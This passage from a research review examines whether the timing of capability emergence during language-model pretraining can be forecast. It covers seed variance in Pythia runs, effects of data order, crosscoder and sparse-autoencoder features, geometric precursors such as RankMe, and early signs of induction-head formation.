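In two of these models, R² went up while the error grew by half or more. The published R² for OLMo 2 13B is too high to fit the ordinary definition. An average error of 0.242 implies an average squared error of at least 0.059, and scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so R² could be no higher than 0.77. The figure is probably a squared correlation, which doesn't depend on whether a curve is too high or too low as long as it has the right shape. A curve with the right shape and an error of 24 points could still badly mispredict when a model reaches 80% accuracy.

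### Whether this is a forecast

The formula predicts a held-out task's score from the other tasks' scores at the same point in training, not from earlier scores. Predicting the score at 400 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores at 400 billion tokens, and by then the held-out task could be tested too. The method could still save some testing by filling in one task's missing curve from the others.

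Another problem is that Liu, Sun and colleagues built the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly. The checkpoint that supplies a task's vector can therefore already do the task at least some of the time, and the predicted curve for earlier checkpoints is reconstructed using knowledge of what the model later learned. A capability that no checkpoint has yet shown has no vector, which may also be why the test covers only 26 of the 38 composites.

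The held-out tasks were also closely similar to some of the others. Capitalising a translation from French differs from capitalising one from Spanish only in the language, so it isn't surprising that the model learns both at about the same time. Many composite tasks also start near zero and rise late, so their average curve would probably predict a new one fairly well without any vectors. The vectors are useful to the extent that they improve on that average. A hazardous capability would be harder to predict if none of the tests closely resembled it.

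A real forecast could use only information available when it was made. At 200 billion tokens, for example, the forecaster would build function vectors from that checkpoint or earlier ones, without relying on correct answers to the target task, and predict the model's accuracy on that task at 400 billion. The other tasks' scores at 400 billion would also be unknown, but the forecaster could estimate them from a finished model that learned the tasks in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues propose using their tasks to check whether a model is developing ahead of or behind schedule. The agreement between models somewhat supports that use, and supports it more than the function vectors do, because one model's finished timetable is available before the next model's training begins.

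### Shared phases of word prediction

All ten models in that study are transformers, so their shared order might come from the transformer design. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared transformers with two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, though they studied the prediction of individual words instead of skills. They trained each design with six seeds, and for any given seed, the three designs read the same text in the same order. They also analyzed public GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

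At each checkpoint they compared the probability that the model gave to a word with simpler estimates from counts of the training text. The estimate from n-grams, or sequences of n words, is

P(word | previous n − 1 words) = count of all n words together / count of the previous n − 1.

With n = 1, the estimate is how common the word is. With n = 3, the estimate for "mat" after "on the" is the share of occurrences of "on the" that are followed by "mat". If the full sequence never occurs in the text, the estimate uses a shorter one. The words came from sentences absent from the training data, so no model could have memorised them.

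In every model, the correlation between its word probabilities and single-word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlation with the frequency of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. This pattern, which Trott describes, held across all three designs, two training corpora and sizes from 14 million parameters upward. Among the newly trained models, the word probabilities of any two correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 on, even when their designs differed. Word frequency, the frequency of longer sequences, and similarity in meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

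This order is the most stable anyone has measured across language models, probably because the text largely determines it. A common word appears thousands of times before most five-word sequences containing it have appeared twice, so any learner that improves with repetition will learn the frequencies of single words first.

The phases also give little information about when a model learns a particular skill. Two models could both be moving from three-word to four-word sequences while one has learned to add and the other hasn't. The two findings can be combined only if someone shows that certain skills reliably appear in certain phases. Choshen and colleagues took a step towards this by comparing their models with simpler ones. Early in training, their models' successes and failures on grammar resembled those of a model that sees the preceding words without their order. Later, they became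 less like that model's and more like those of n-gram models.

### Changing the order of the data

Developers usually shuffle their training text, so the models above were trained on roughly the same mixture throughout. If the order of learning comes mainly from the data, sorting the text should change it. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens in four orders. One was random, and the other three sorted passages by the age at which people learn the words in them, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are.

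To compare the runs, they calculated 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size, at each checkpoint. They fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, which assumes that a run is in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with certain probabilities. Each state has its own typical values of the statistics. When they fitted five states jointly to runs of a 14-million-parameter language model, the runs passed through the same sequence of states under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each. Runs sorted by word frequency stayed longer in one of the middle states, and runs sorted by age of learning or by verbs stayed longer in the next.

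These states describe the models' weights rather than what the models can do, so a fixed sequence of states at a variable pace is less useful for forecasting capabilities than it looks. Weights tend to grow during training whatever the text contains, and if the states mostly tracked this growth, their sequence would look the same for any data. Fitting one set of states to all the runs also makes a shared description more likely, although the runs could still have visited the states in different orders.

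The order of the training data did affect the models' skills. After 300 billion tokens, models with 14 to 410 million parameters that were trained on text sorted by verbs scored about 9 points higher, averaged across sizes, on one type of question than models trained on shuffled text. Sorting by word frequency lowered scores by about 14 points on sentences with phrases such as "at most". These are differences in final scores, so they don't show which skill came first, but they do show that two runs can go through the same sequence of weight states and end up with different abilities.

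Sorting by frequency also changed the order of subjects, with much of the programming material coming early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. In the linear network, a pattern grows in proportion to its share of the current data, so we expect a model trained on the sorted text to learn programming skills earlier than one trained on shuffled text. Running the tasks of Liu, Sun and colleagues on these checkpoints, along with some programming tasks, would test whether skills still appear in the same order.

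The question matters in practice because developers no longer keep the data mixture constant. Elgaar and Amiri note that Llama 3's developers changed the mixture during training, and that OLMo 2's training ends with a shorter stage that contains more high-quality text. The first trillion tokens of an OLMo model probably come before that stage, so the published order may not describe what the model learns at the end.

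Training a model on other data before ordinary text can also change how fast it learns. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on 2.5 billion tokens of symbolic formal logic, then on the same text as an ordinary model. The first model reached an average of 80% on the 17 tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the second. Predicting its progress from the ordinary model's would have been off by more than a third of the whole run, even though both models had the same size and design and were trained on the same text.

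The exact gap is uncertain. The ordinary model finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% and then slipped back, and small fluctuations affect when such a crossing happens. Each condition also had only one full run. Because Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if a model with some symbolic training had learned it, they would have dropped any task that only the ordinary model learned. They compared average scores and groups of tasks, not the order in which models learned individual tasks, so logic training might have sped up every skill equally or moved some ahead of others.

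## How much timing varies between random seeds

Liu, Sun and colleagues had only one training run for each model, so when two models learned skills in different orders, the cause could have been their size, their data or chance. Baherwani and colleagues measured the effect of chance using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs of each size that differed only in their seed.

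### The same skill at different steps

They tested four skills, using one prompt for each. In the copying task, the prompt gives a string of characters, then repeats it without the last character, which the model has to supply. The other tasks are completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives something in a sentence about John and Mary.

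Baherwani and colleagues dated each skill to the first checkpoint where the model predicted the correct next token. They found that checkpoint by binary search, testing the middle one, then the middle of the half that must contain the change, and so on. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model keeps a skill once it has learned it, which they checked for their models. The Go program's errors on ladders fluctuated, so models don't keep every skill they learn.

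Runs of the same size learned to copy at very different steps, and some of the smaller models never did within the 143,000 steps of training. All ten models succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The other skills followed the same trend but differed in difficulty. Even small models learned early to complete a repeated word, but models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, often failed the John and Mary task.

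A single prompt is a narrow test of copying. Models learned to copy different strings at different steps. The ten largest models all passed the original test, but only seven could copy every string in a follow-up test. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore be specific to the prompt, and averaging over many strings would probably make the measured timing vary less between seeds.

### Attention patterns as the bottleneck

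An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and brings in information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. These weights form the head's attention pattern. A model can copy a string by using two heads with different patterns. One gives the most weight to the previous token, so that each position also carries information about the token before it. The other finds where the current token appeared earlier and copies the token that followed. In the run that Baherwani and colleagues illustrate, two heads spread their weights almost evenly at one checkpoint and had formed these patterns by the next, when the model also began to copy.

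To test whether the attention patterns caused the change, the researchers copied them from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint before it and changed nothing else. They did this for one head at a time, picked the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right answer, and then replaced the patterns of all 16 together. This recovered most of the gain. Replacing fewer patterns recovered less, so the skill depended on several heads. The earlier checkpoint could evidently already do most of the rest of the task and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

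Because they chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, the measured gain is somewhat inflated. A stricter test would choose the heads on one string and replace their patterns on another. The overlap between prompts suggests this would work at least partly. In the largest models, the sets of heads for two different strings shared 23% of their members on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads.

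Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues studied how hard it is to find one in their artificial task, which they call a linear map and which has 16 output bits. Each output depends on whether the sum of three input bits is odd or even. If an output depends on inputs 2, 7 and 11, a network that uses only inputs 2 and 7 does no better than guessing, because input 11 reverses the answer half the time. There are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, and a nearly right choice is no more accurate than a completely wrong one.

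The networks had one layer and eight heads. In one run, two heads spread their attention almost evenly at step 2,500, but by step 3,000 they picked out the inputs for one particular output, and the loss on that output fell sharply. Networks trained from other seeds learned the outputs in different orders and at different times. When Baherwani and colleagues raised every head's attention scores at the correct positions, the networks learned the whole task almost at once, without long plateaus, so nearly all of the original training time had gone into finding those positions.

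The search also gets harder as the input grows. With eight input bits, networks learned the task regardless of how many bits each output depended on. With 32, they almost always failed to learn it within 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

More heads made learning more efficient, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern separately. This could help larger models learn the skill earlier and more reliably. If every head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at each step, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. With an average wait of 60,000 steps, about 9% of runs will still lack the skill after 143,000 steps. Doubling the number of heads halves the average wait to 30,000 steps and cuts that share to under 1%.

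An exponential wait has a standard deviation equal to its average. This probably overstates how random learning is, since Barak and colleagues found that networks don't learn odd-or-even tasks by blind guessing. But small differences at the start can cause long delays. In the linear network, a mode with a singular value of 1 takes 50% longer to reach half its final strength if it starts at 0.001 instead of 0.01. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives a similar account of grokking, in which the network stays near an unstable balance point and noise helps determine when it leaves.

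### Runs that learn something else

A run that lacks a skill at the end of training may need more training, or it may have settled on a different solution. Zhao and colleagues found the second case in a grammar task. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two rules. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other uses only word order, for example by moving the first auxiliary. Given "the cat that has slept is hungry", the first rule correctly produces "is the cat that has slept hungry?", while the second produces "has the cat that slept is hungry?"

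Each setting was trained with 80 seeds and tested on sentences where the rules disagree. Six-layer models did better on average than three-layer models, but their scores split into more extreme groups. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

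In a second experiment, the split disappeared in the larger model. Zhao and colleagues took two trained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained each model further with 80 seeds. The new training data combined news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher.

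This second split reflects format more than knowledge, since the models near 0% had failed to answer in the required form. Still, someone monitoring only the loss could not have told which runs would be able to do so, because the training losses of the 80 runs formed a single smooth cluster.

Both experiments compare finished models, so they show whether a run learned a skill but not when it did. A run that learns the wrong rule is worse for a forecaster than a slow one, because the predicted skill will never appear.

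### Fifty runs with shared phases

Baherwani and colleagues took their Pythia runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of fifty runs created by adding nine new seeds to each of five existing models. Training looks much more regular in the measurements reported in *PolyPythias* itself. On average, the models began to give better than random answers around step 1,000, whatever their size or seed. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also began to improve around then and levelled off for most tasks around step 10,000.

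Runs with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs question by question using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the models were making the same early mistakes, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

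They also fitted a five-state hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, the method that Elgaar and Amiri later used to compare data orders. Nearly all the runs passed through the states in the same sequence. The table gives the average training step, in thousands, at which each change of state happened, and how much that step varied between seeds.

| Model size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
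|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The last row leaves out two outliers, the 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4. Their loss spiked during training, their scores dropped, and they returned to earlier states. Their weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before the scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed these statistics from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

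The timing of some attention patterns also varies much less between seeds than that of the skills Baherwani and colleagues tested. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes. These heads typically appeared between steps 512 and 2,000 in every seed, slightly earlier in larger models, though in different places in the network.

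Heads that continue a repeated sequence, called induction heads, are similarly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that they begin to form after about

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

training steps, where B is the number of text sequences per step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling B reduces the number of steps by 23%, and doubling C reduces it by 35%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. For six combinations of B and C, they trained two more seeds each. If the published times are base-10 logarithms, as their size suggests, the standard deviation between seeds was only about 2% to 16%.

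The likely reason is that training text exercises some skills more often than others. Looking at the previous token or noticing a repeated phrase helps on almost any text, so every run gets constant practice. Sentences that require the model to tell the giver from the receiver are much rarer, and long strings that repeat exactly are rarer still. A skill can also need several heads to form the right patterns together, so it may come late even when one of those patterns forms on time. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* likewise reports that sudden changes in the loss on individual tokens were surprisingly consistent across five runs, so abrupt changes don't necessarily happen at random times.

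### How a stable order survives random timing

Individual skills can have unpredictable dates even if the overall order is fairly stable. Suppose that the steps at which a model learns two skills, A and B, are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of 5,000 × √2, or about 7,070. If A comes at step 20,000 on average and B at step 30,000, the probability that B comes first is

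P(B before A) = Φ(−10,000 / 7,070) = Φ(−1.41) ≈ 8%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows how quickly this probability rises as the averages get closer.

| Average step for A | Average step for B | Runs in which B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 8% |
| 20,000 | 25,000 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 22,000 | 39% |

For a long list of skills, the correlation between two runs depends on how widely the skills' average learning dates are spread compared with the random variation between seeds. The expected correlation is roughly V / (V + σ²), where V is the variance of the average dates and σ is the standard deviation between seeds. If σ is 5,000 steps, the expected correlation is 0.97 when the average dates are spread evenly over 100,000 steps, and 0.57 when they are spread evenly over 20,000 steps.

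Liu, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across models. To produce that correlation, the dates at which models learn the skills would have to be spread over about 36,000 steps. If there were 90 skills, neighbours on the list would be only 400 steps apart on average and would swap places in about 48% of runs. Even with a correlation of 0.81, the order of two neighbouring skills can therefore be almost unpredictable.

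Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, found the same combination in real networks. He trained small transformers of six sizes on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and arithmetic, and repeated this with three seeds. The step at which a network learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but the networks always learned the easy tasks early and the hard ones late. The order among the hard tasks was less consistent. At medium difficulty, the networks in his main runs learned multiplication and remainders within 500 steps of each other at every size, and each task came first at three of the six sizes.

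The invented example assumes that the two dates are independent. But some runs probably learn everything slowly, and a delay that affects both skills equally doesn't change their order. If the dates correlate at 0.5 across seeds, the swap rate falls from 8% to 2% for the distant pair, but only from 39% to 34% for the close one.

### Forecasting from one large run

A developer usually trains a large model only once, so the average over many seeds matters less than what that one run will do. Suppose one earlier run of the same model learned a skill at step 20,000, and the standard deviation between seeds is again 5,000. The 95% range for the next run is about step 6,000 to 34,000, because either run could be unusually early or late. With ten earlier runs that averaged 20,000, the range narrows to about 9,700 to 30,300. More runs would hardly narrow it further, since most of the remaining uncertainty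 comes from the new run's own seed.

This is enough to predict that the model will copy a string before it learns a skill that usually comes 50,000 steps later, but not to predict which of several closely spaced skills comes next, or to justify testing for a skill only once, shortly before it is expected. If some runs never learn the skill, the forecast should also include the probability that it won't appear.

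It is unclear whether timing becomes more predictable with scale. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models failed less often and learned earlier, but timing may not vary less among the runs that succeed. In the weight statistics, which track changes in the weights rather than in skills, the spread was widest at the largest size, even without the outliers. The standard deviation there was 22,600 steps around an average of 18,000, so at least one run made the first change very late.

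The experiments of Zhao and colleagues suggest that variation between seeds depends on how a model's size compares with what the skill requires. Every seed fails if the model is far too small, and nearly every seed succeeds, probably early, if it is much larger than necessary. The outcome varies most at sizes in between, where success and failure are both likely. If so, scaling up a model would make the skills that earlier models could learn more dependable, but the skills that the new model is only just able to learn would remain unpredictable. A dangerous capability that no earlier model had would probably be among those unpredictable skills.

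None of these studies measured when individual skills appeared across seeds in a model above 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only elementary skills in models below a billion parameters. The comparisons of larger models use final scores instead. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, and still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed. By contrast, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) found average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, though scores on the grammar test BLiMP differed by up to 1.6 points. An average over many tasks could stay that steady even if the runs learned individual skills at different times.

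The ten Pythia seeds per size change both the starting weights and the order of the text, so it is also uncertain how much of the variation comes from each. EleutherAI, which publishes the Pythia models, has released extra 160M runs that change only the starting weights, and researchers could date skills again on those. For larger models, the obstacle is access. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, each with 21 intermediate checkpoints over 210 billion tokens, but those checkpoints were not public. Even if they were, one checkpoint every 10 billion tokens would be too coarse to date the skills that models learn early.

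## Internal signs that precede a visible capability

The point in training at which a model learns a skill can vary so much between random seeds that earlier runs often predict the next one poorly. A signal from inside the current run could predict the timing better if it appeared before the skill. Nanda and colleagues could detect such early progress in grokking only because they already knew the algorithm the network would end up learning. Other researchers have looked for early signs in image generators and language models, where usually nobody knows the algorithm in advance.

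### Capabilities that ordinary prompts do not elicit

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models, which turn noise into images, to draw large or small circles in red or blue on request. They treated colour and size as the axes of a "concept space", so the four kinds of circle are the corners of a square. They trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested them on drawing small blue ones. Separate classifiers judged the colour and size of each drawing, which let the team plot a model's path through the square during training.

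A quantity they call concept signal set the order of learning:

σᵢ = |∂G(z)/∂zᵢ|,

where z lists the values of the concepts and G turns them into an image. The signal measures how much the image changes when concept i changes. Bright red against bright blue gives a strong colour signal, and two similar purples give a weak one. Park and colleagues varied the colour contrast and the size difference, and counted the steps a model needed to reach 80% accuracy on the unseen circles. Models learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger. This resembles the linear network, where stronger patterns come first, and here too one can work out the order from the data before training.

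When size had a stronger signal than colour, a model asked for a small blue circle at first drew a small red one. Later in training, its outputs turned abruptly towards blue. Park and colleagues suspected that at this turn the model could already control colour and size separately, even though ordinary prompts still produced the wrong circle. They tested checkpoints from five runs by either adding the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt or exaggerating the colour in the prompt itself, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods produced the right circle in all five runs from about step 6,000, whereas ordinary prompts did so from about step 8,000 in some runs and never in others.

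Neither method worked before about step 6,000, so something in the model must have changed around then. This suggests that the exaggerated prompt does more than compensate for a model that draws colours too faintly. The team also took the module that processes the prompt from the end of a successful run and inserted it into earlier checkpoints of that run. With this module, the checkpoints could draw small blue circles from about the same step at which the other two methods began to work. Training after that point seems mostly to have taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

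The delay can be much longer than 2,000 steps. In a test on photographs of faces, the team asked the model for women wearing hats, a combination missing from the training data. Intervening on the model's activations began to produce these images after about 500,000 steps, but ordinary prompts still failed after two million. Incomplete labels also hid an ability. When the researchers removed the word "red" from half the prompts for red triangles, exaggerated prompts for blue triangles worked after about 1,000 steps, but ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

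Like testing the Hex program with its search switched on, these interventions show what a model can already do. They don't predict whether or when ordinary prompts will start to work. The tester also has to know which concept to strengthen.

### Features in language models

A language model has too many concepts for anyone to list, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions in the model's activations and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers label these directions, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. If they train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they have to match the features in one to those in the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that this matching is error-prone, because dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

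A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for many checkpoints:

1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer.
2. For each token, combine the activations from all checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from this shared list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint.
4. Adjust the crosscoder until the rebuilt activations are accurate, with a penalty for strong features and long directions.

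If aₜ stands for the activations at checkpoint t, the second and third steps are

f = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ + b) and âₜ = Dₜf + cₜ,

where f is the list of feature strengths, âₜ is the rebuilt activation, the function σ sets weak features to zero, and training determines everything else. Each feature has its own direction in every Dₜ. The penalty shrinks that direction almost to nothing at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help, so its length over time shows when the feature formed.

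Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this to 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after the models had mostly learned the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The team also trained ordinary probes to detect the features at each checkpoint, to check that the length of a direction reflects the strength of a feature. Longer directions went with lower probe errors, with an average correlation of −0.87.

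In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared first, at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which help continue a repeated sequence, and features that depend on the wider context came later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, features that another language model rated as more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation among 100 features was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

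Ge and colleagues studied the link between features and behaviour using sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with the first noun. Features for plural nouns formed before features that mark phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted the model's ability to make the verb agree, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. They evidently matter for agreement, but the team didn't measure how long they appeared before the model acquired the ability.

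The induction features seem to have formed after the basic skill. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found that five Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters all began to copy repeated sequences at about 2.1 billion tokens, or step 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the 6.9B model learned to copy much later, so most of its induction features probably formed when it could already copy. They may have refined the skill for particular words or contexts. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) likewise found that features kept developing after accuracy had levelled off, changing from detectors of single tokens into detectors of broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs.

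A crosscoder is also retrospective, because it computes each feature's strength by combining activations from early and late checkpoints. Someone monitoring a run could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints saved so far, but would have to retrain or extend it as new checkpoints arrived. Even then, it would show only features that had already formed.

*The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) used a simpler method on a larger model. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of Pythia 12B, using about 26,000 exam questions, then applied it to 25 checkpoints from the same run. Fewer than 3% of the labelled features were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active by the end. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from very early on, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business stayed inactive until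 about step 10,000.

This order is hard to interpret. The dictionary comes from the finished model, so a subject seems absent if an early checkpoint represents it in a different direction. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction drastically around step 1,000. The subject labels also overlap. The feature labelled "Business and Economic Dynamics" was the best match for both "economics" and "business", yet economics counts as early and business as late. The difference must come from the other features counted for each subject. Sawmya and colleagues didn't compare these dates with the model's exam accuracy, so their results don't give a lead time.

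A feature may also be present without affecting the output. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested this at eight checkpoints in each of seven models. They split the activations into components and gave each component a weight between 0 and 1. They then looked for weights that minimised

change in the model's predictions + λ × sum of the weights,

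where λ sets the price of keeping a component. The weights they found kept only 6.6% of the possible total and cost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. When the aim was to reproduce the activations instead, the weights kept 73%. Most of the variation in the activations therefore had little effect on the predictions tested, which is a reason not to treat every new feature as a new capability.

This method comes closer to testing what a model uses than a crosscoder does, but it doesn't show when a model learns individual concepts. Bernas and colleagues fit the components anew at each checkpoint without matching them across checkpoints, and they say their results shouldn't be read as onset times. Removing components generally changed the predictions more at later checkpoints in the Pythia models, but less in EuroBERT-210M, one of the other models.

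### Geometric measures and a bifurcation ratio

If a general property of the activations changed before each new skill appeared, monitoring would not require finding and labelling features. *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (Billa, 2026) compared five measures of such properties in transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters. Each network learned eight tasks at once, from copying to multiplication, at three levels of difficulty. This gave 120 points in training at which a network had learned a task at a given level.

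The most successful measure was RankMe, roughly the number of dimensions a network uses to represent a task. It is calculated as

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is each singular value's share of their total. If two directions have equal shares, RankMe is 2. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it is about 1.4. The table shows how often each measure changed before behaviour in the smallest network.

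| Measure | What it describes | Changed before behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Dimensions used by the activations | 86% |
| Fisher effective rank | Spread of the gradients from single examples | about 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of the gradients from different batches | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest curvature of the loss | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | Complexity of the loss near the current weights | 0% |

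RankMe changed a median of about 700 steps before the capability appeared. In the network with 25 million parameters, it changed first in only 25% of cases, because the easy tasks emerged during the first 200 steps, when RankMe fell sharply for every task. Among the hard tasks, it still changed first in 75% of cases.

But coming first didn't make RankMe useful for predicting which task a network would learn next. Its early values put an easy task and a hard task in the right order 88% of the time, but that order was already obvious from the tasks themselves. For pairs of easy tasks, it was right 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these tasks emerged at the same checkpoint, which may have lowered the score. For pairs of hard tasks, it was right 78% of the time, mostly because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest.

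Billa then used pairs of tasks that networks of different sizes learned in different orders. For example, the smallest network learned addition at step 6,000 and modular arithmetic at step 16,000, while the 25-million-parameter network learned modular arithmetic at step 5,300 and addition at step 6,000. RankMe predicted the direction of such reversals only 26% of the time.

RankMe also fell early in Pythia models, but it did not consistently change before individual skills improved. Billa tested seven abilities, including grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. In Pythia 160M, RankMe changed after behaviour did, and in Pythia 410M the results were mixed. Pythia 2.8B improves suddenly at arithmetic around step 65,000, but RankMe for arithmetic showed no distinctive change at that point.

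Billa's explanation is that the small networks trained on the same clearly separated tasks he used to measure RankMe, whereas Pythia trained on ordinary text that mixes many skills. Some Pythia tests also had as few as 16 prompts, so noise may have hidden a weak signal. The result is good reason not to assume that a precursor that works on separate tasks will also work in language models, though it doesn't rule out other internal precursors.

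Yang makes a more positive claim in *Feature Lottery?*. The method attaches a simple clustering model to a network's activations. Its clusters start at the same point and have a width set by a number β, with larger values meaning narrower clusters. They can separate once β exceeds

β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activations in any direction).

The signal is the ratio β/β_c, which crosses 1 when the clusters become narrow enough to separate. Calculating it during training requires no labelled examples.

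In networks learning modular addition, the ratio crossed 1 at about step 37, and the networks generalised at about step 8,900. Yang therefore describes a network as eligible to grok thousands of steps before its accuracy on unseen sums improves. But the ratio also crossed 1 at about step 36 in three runs without weight decay. None of these had grokked when training stopped at step 50,000, though they finished with higher ratios than the runs that grokked.

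The ratio doesn't predict when grokking will happen either. As Yang reduced weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1, the average time to grokking rose from 8,900 steps to about 147,000, roughly in proportion to weight decay raised to the power −1.23. By that formula, halving weight decay makes grokking take about 2.3 times as long. The crossing stayed at step 36 or 37 throughout, so the timing can be predicted only from the weight decay, which the developer chose in advance.

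Yang also trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a finished language model, Pythia 160M. The features that responded most consistently to one part of speech after 5% of the autoencoder's training were still much more consistent than the others at the end. This could help someone training an autoencoder, but it doesn't show when Pythia learned anything, because Pythia's weights never changed. When Yang attached the clustering model directly to Pythia's activations, the ratio was above 1 from the start, so there was no crossing.

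The two studies conflict less than their claims suggest. Billa asked whether a measure could distinguish eight tasks within one network, while each of Yang's grokking networks learned only one. Both found that activations reorganise very early in training, well before a network learns anything difficult, but neither found that this change predicts which skill the network will learn or when.

### Precursors with a known mechanism

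The best forecasts so far are for copying, because researchers know that the previous-token head usually has to form before the induction head can. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed, and used the previous-token head's appearance to predict when each would learn to copy. The rank correlation between the times of the two events was 0.977, and the median warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training. The best threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

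The 30 networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so guessing the middle of that range would have been off by at most 875 steps. The signal was much more precise. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The same rule then worked in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and less repetitive text, and in 9 of 10 with a new artificial language.

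Howe also checked for false alarms, using networks that could never learn to copy because their training text contained no repetition or they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. But in a language where the previous token was useful for another reason, the head formed in all ten networks that couldn't learn to copy, causing false alarms. The most reliable signal required both the head and a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint, which removed these false alarms and lengthened the median warning to 1,900 steps.

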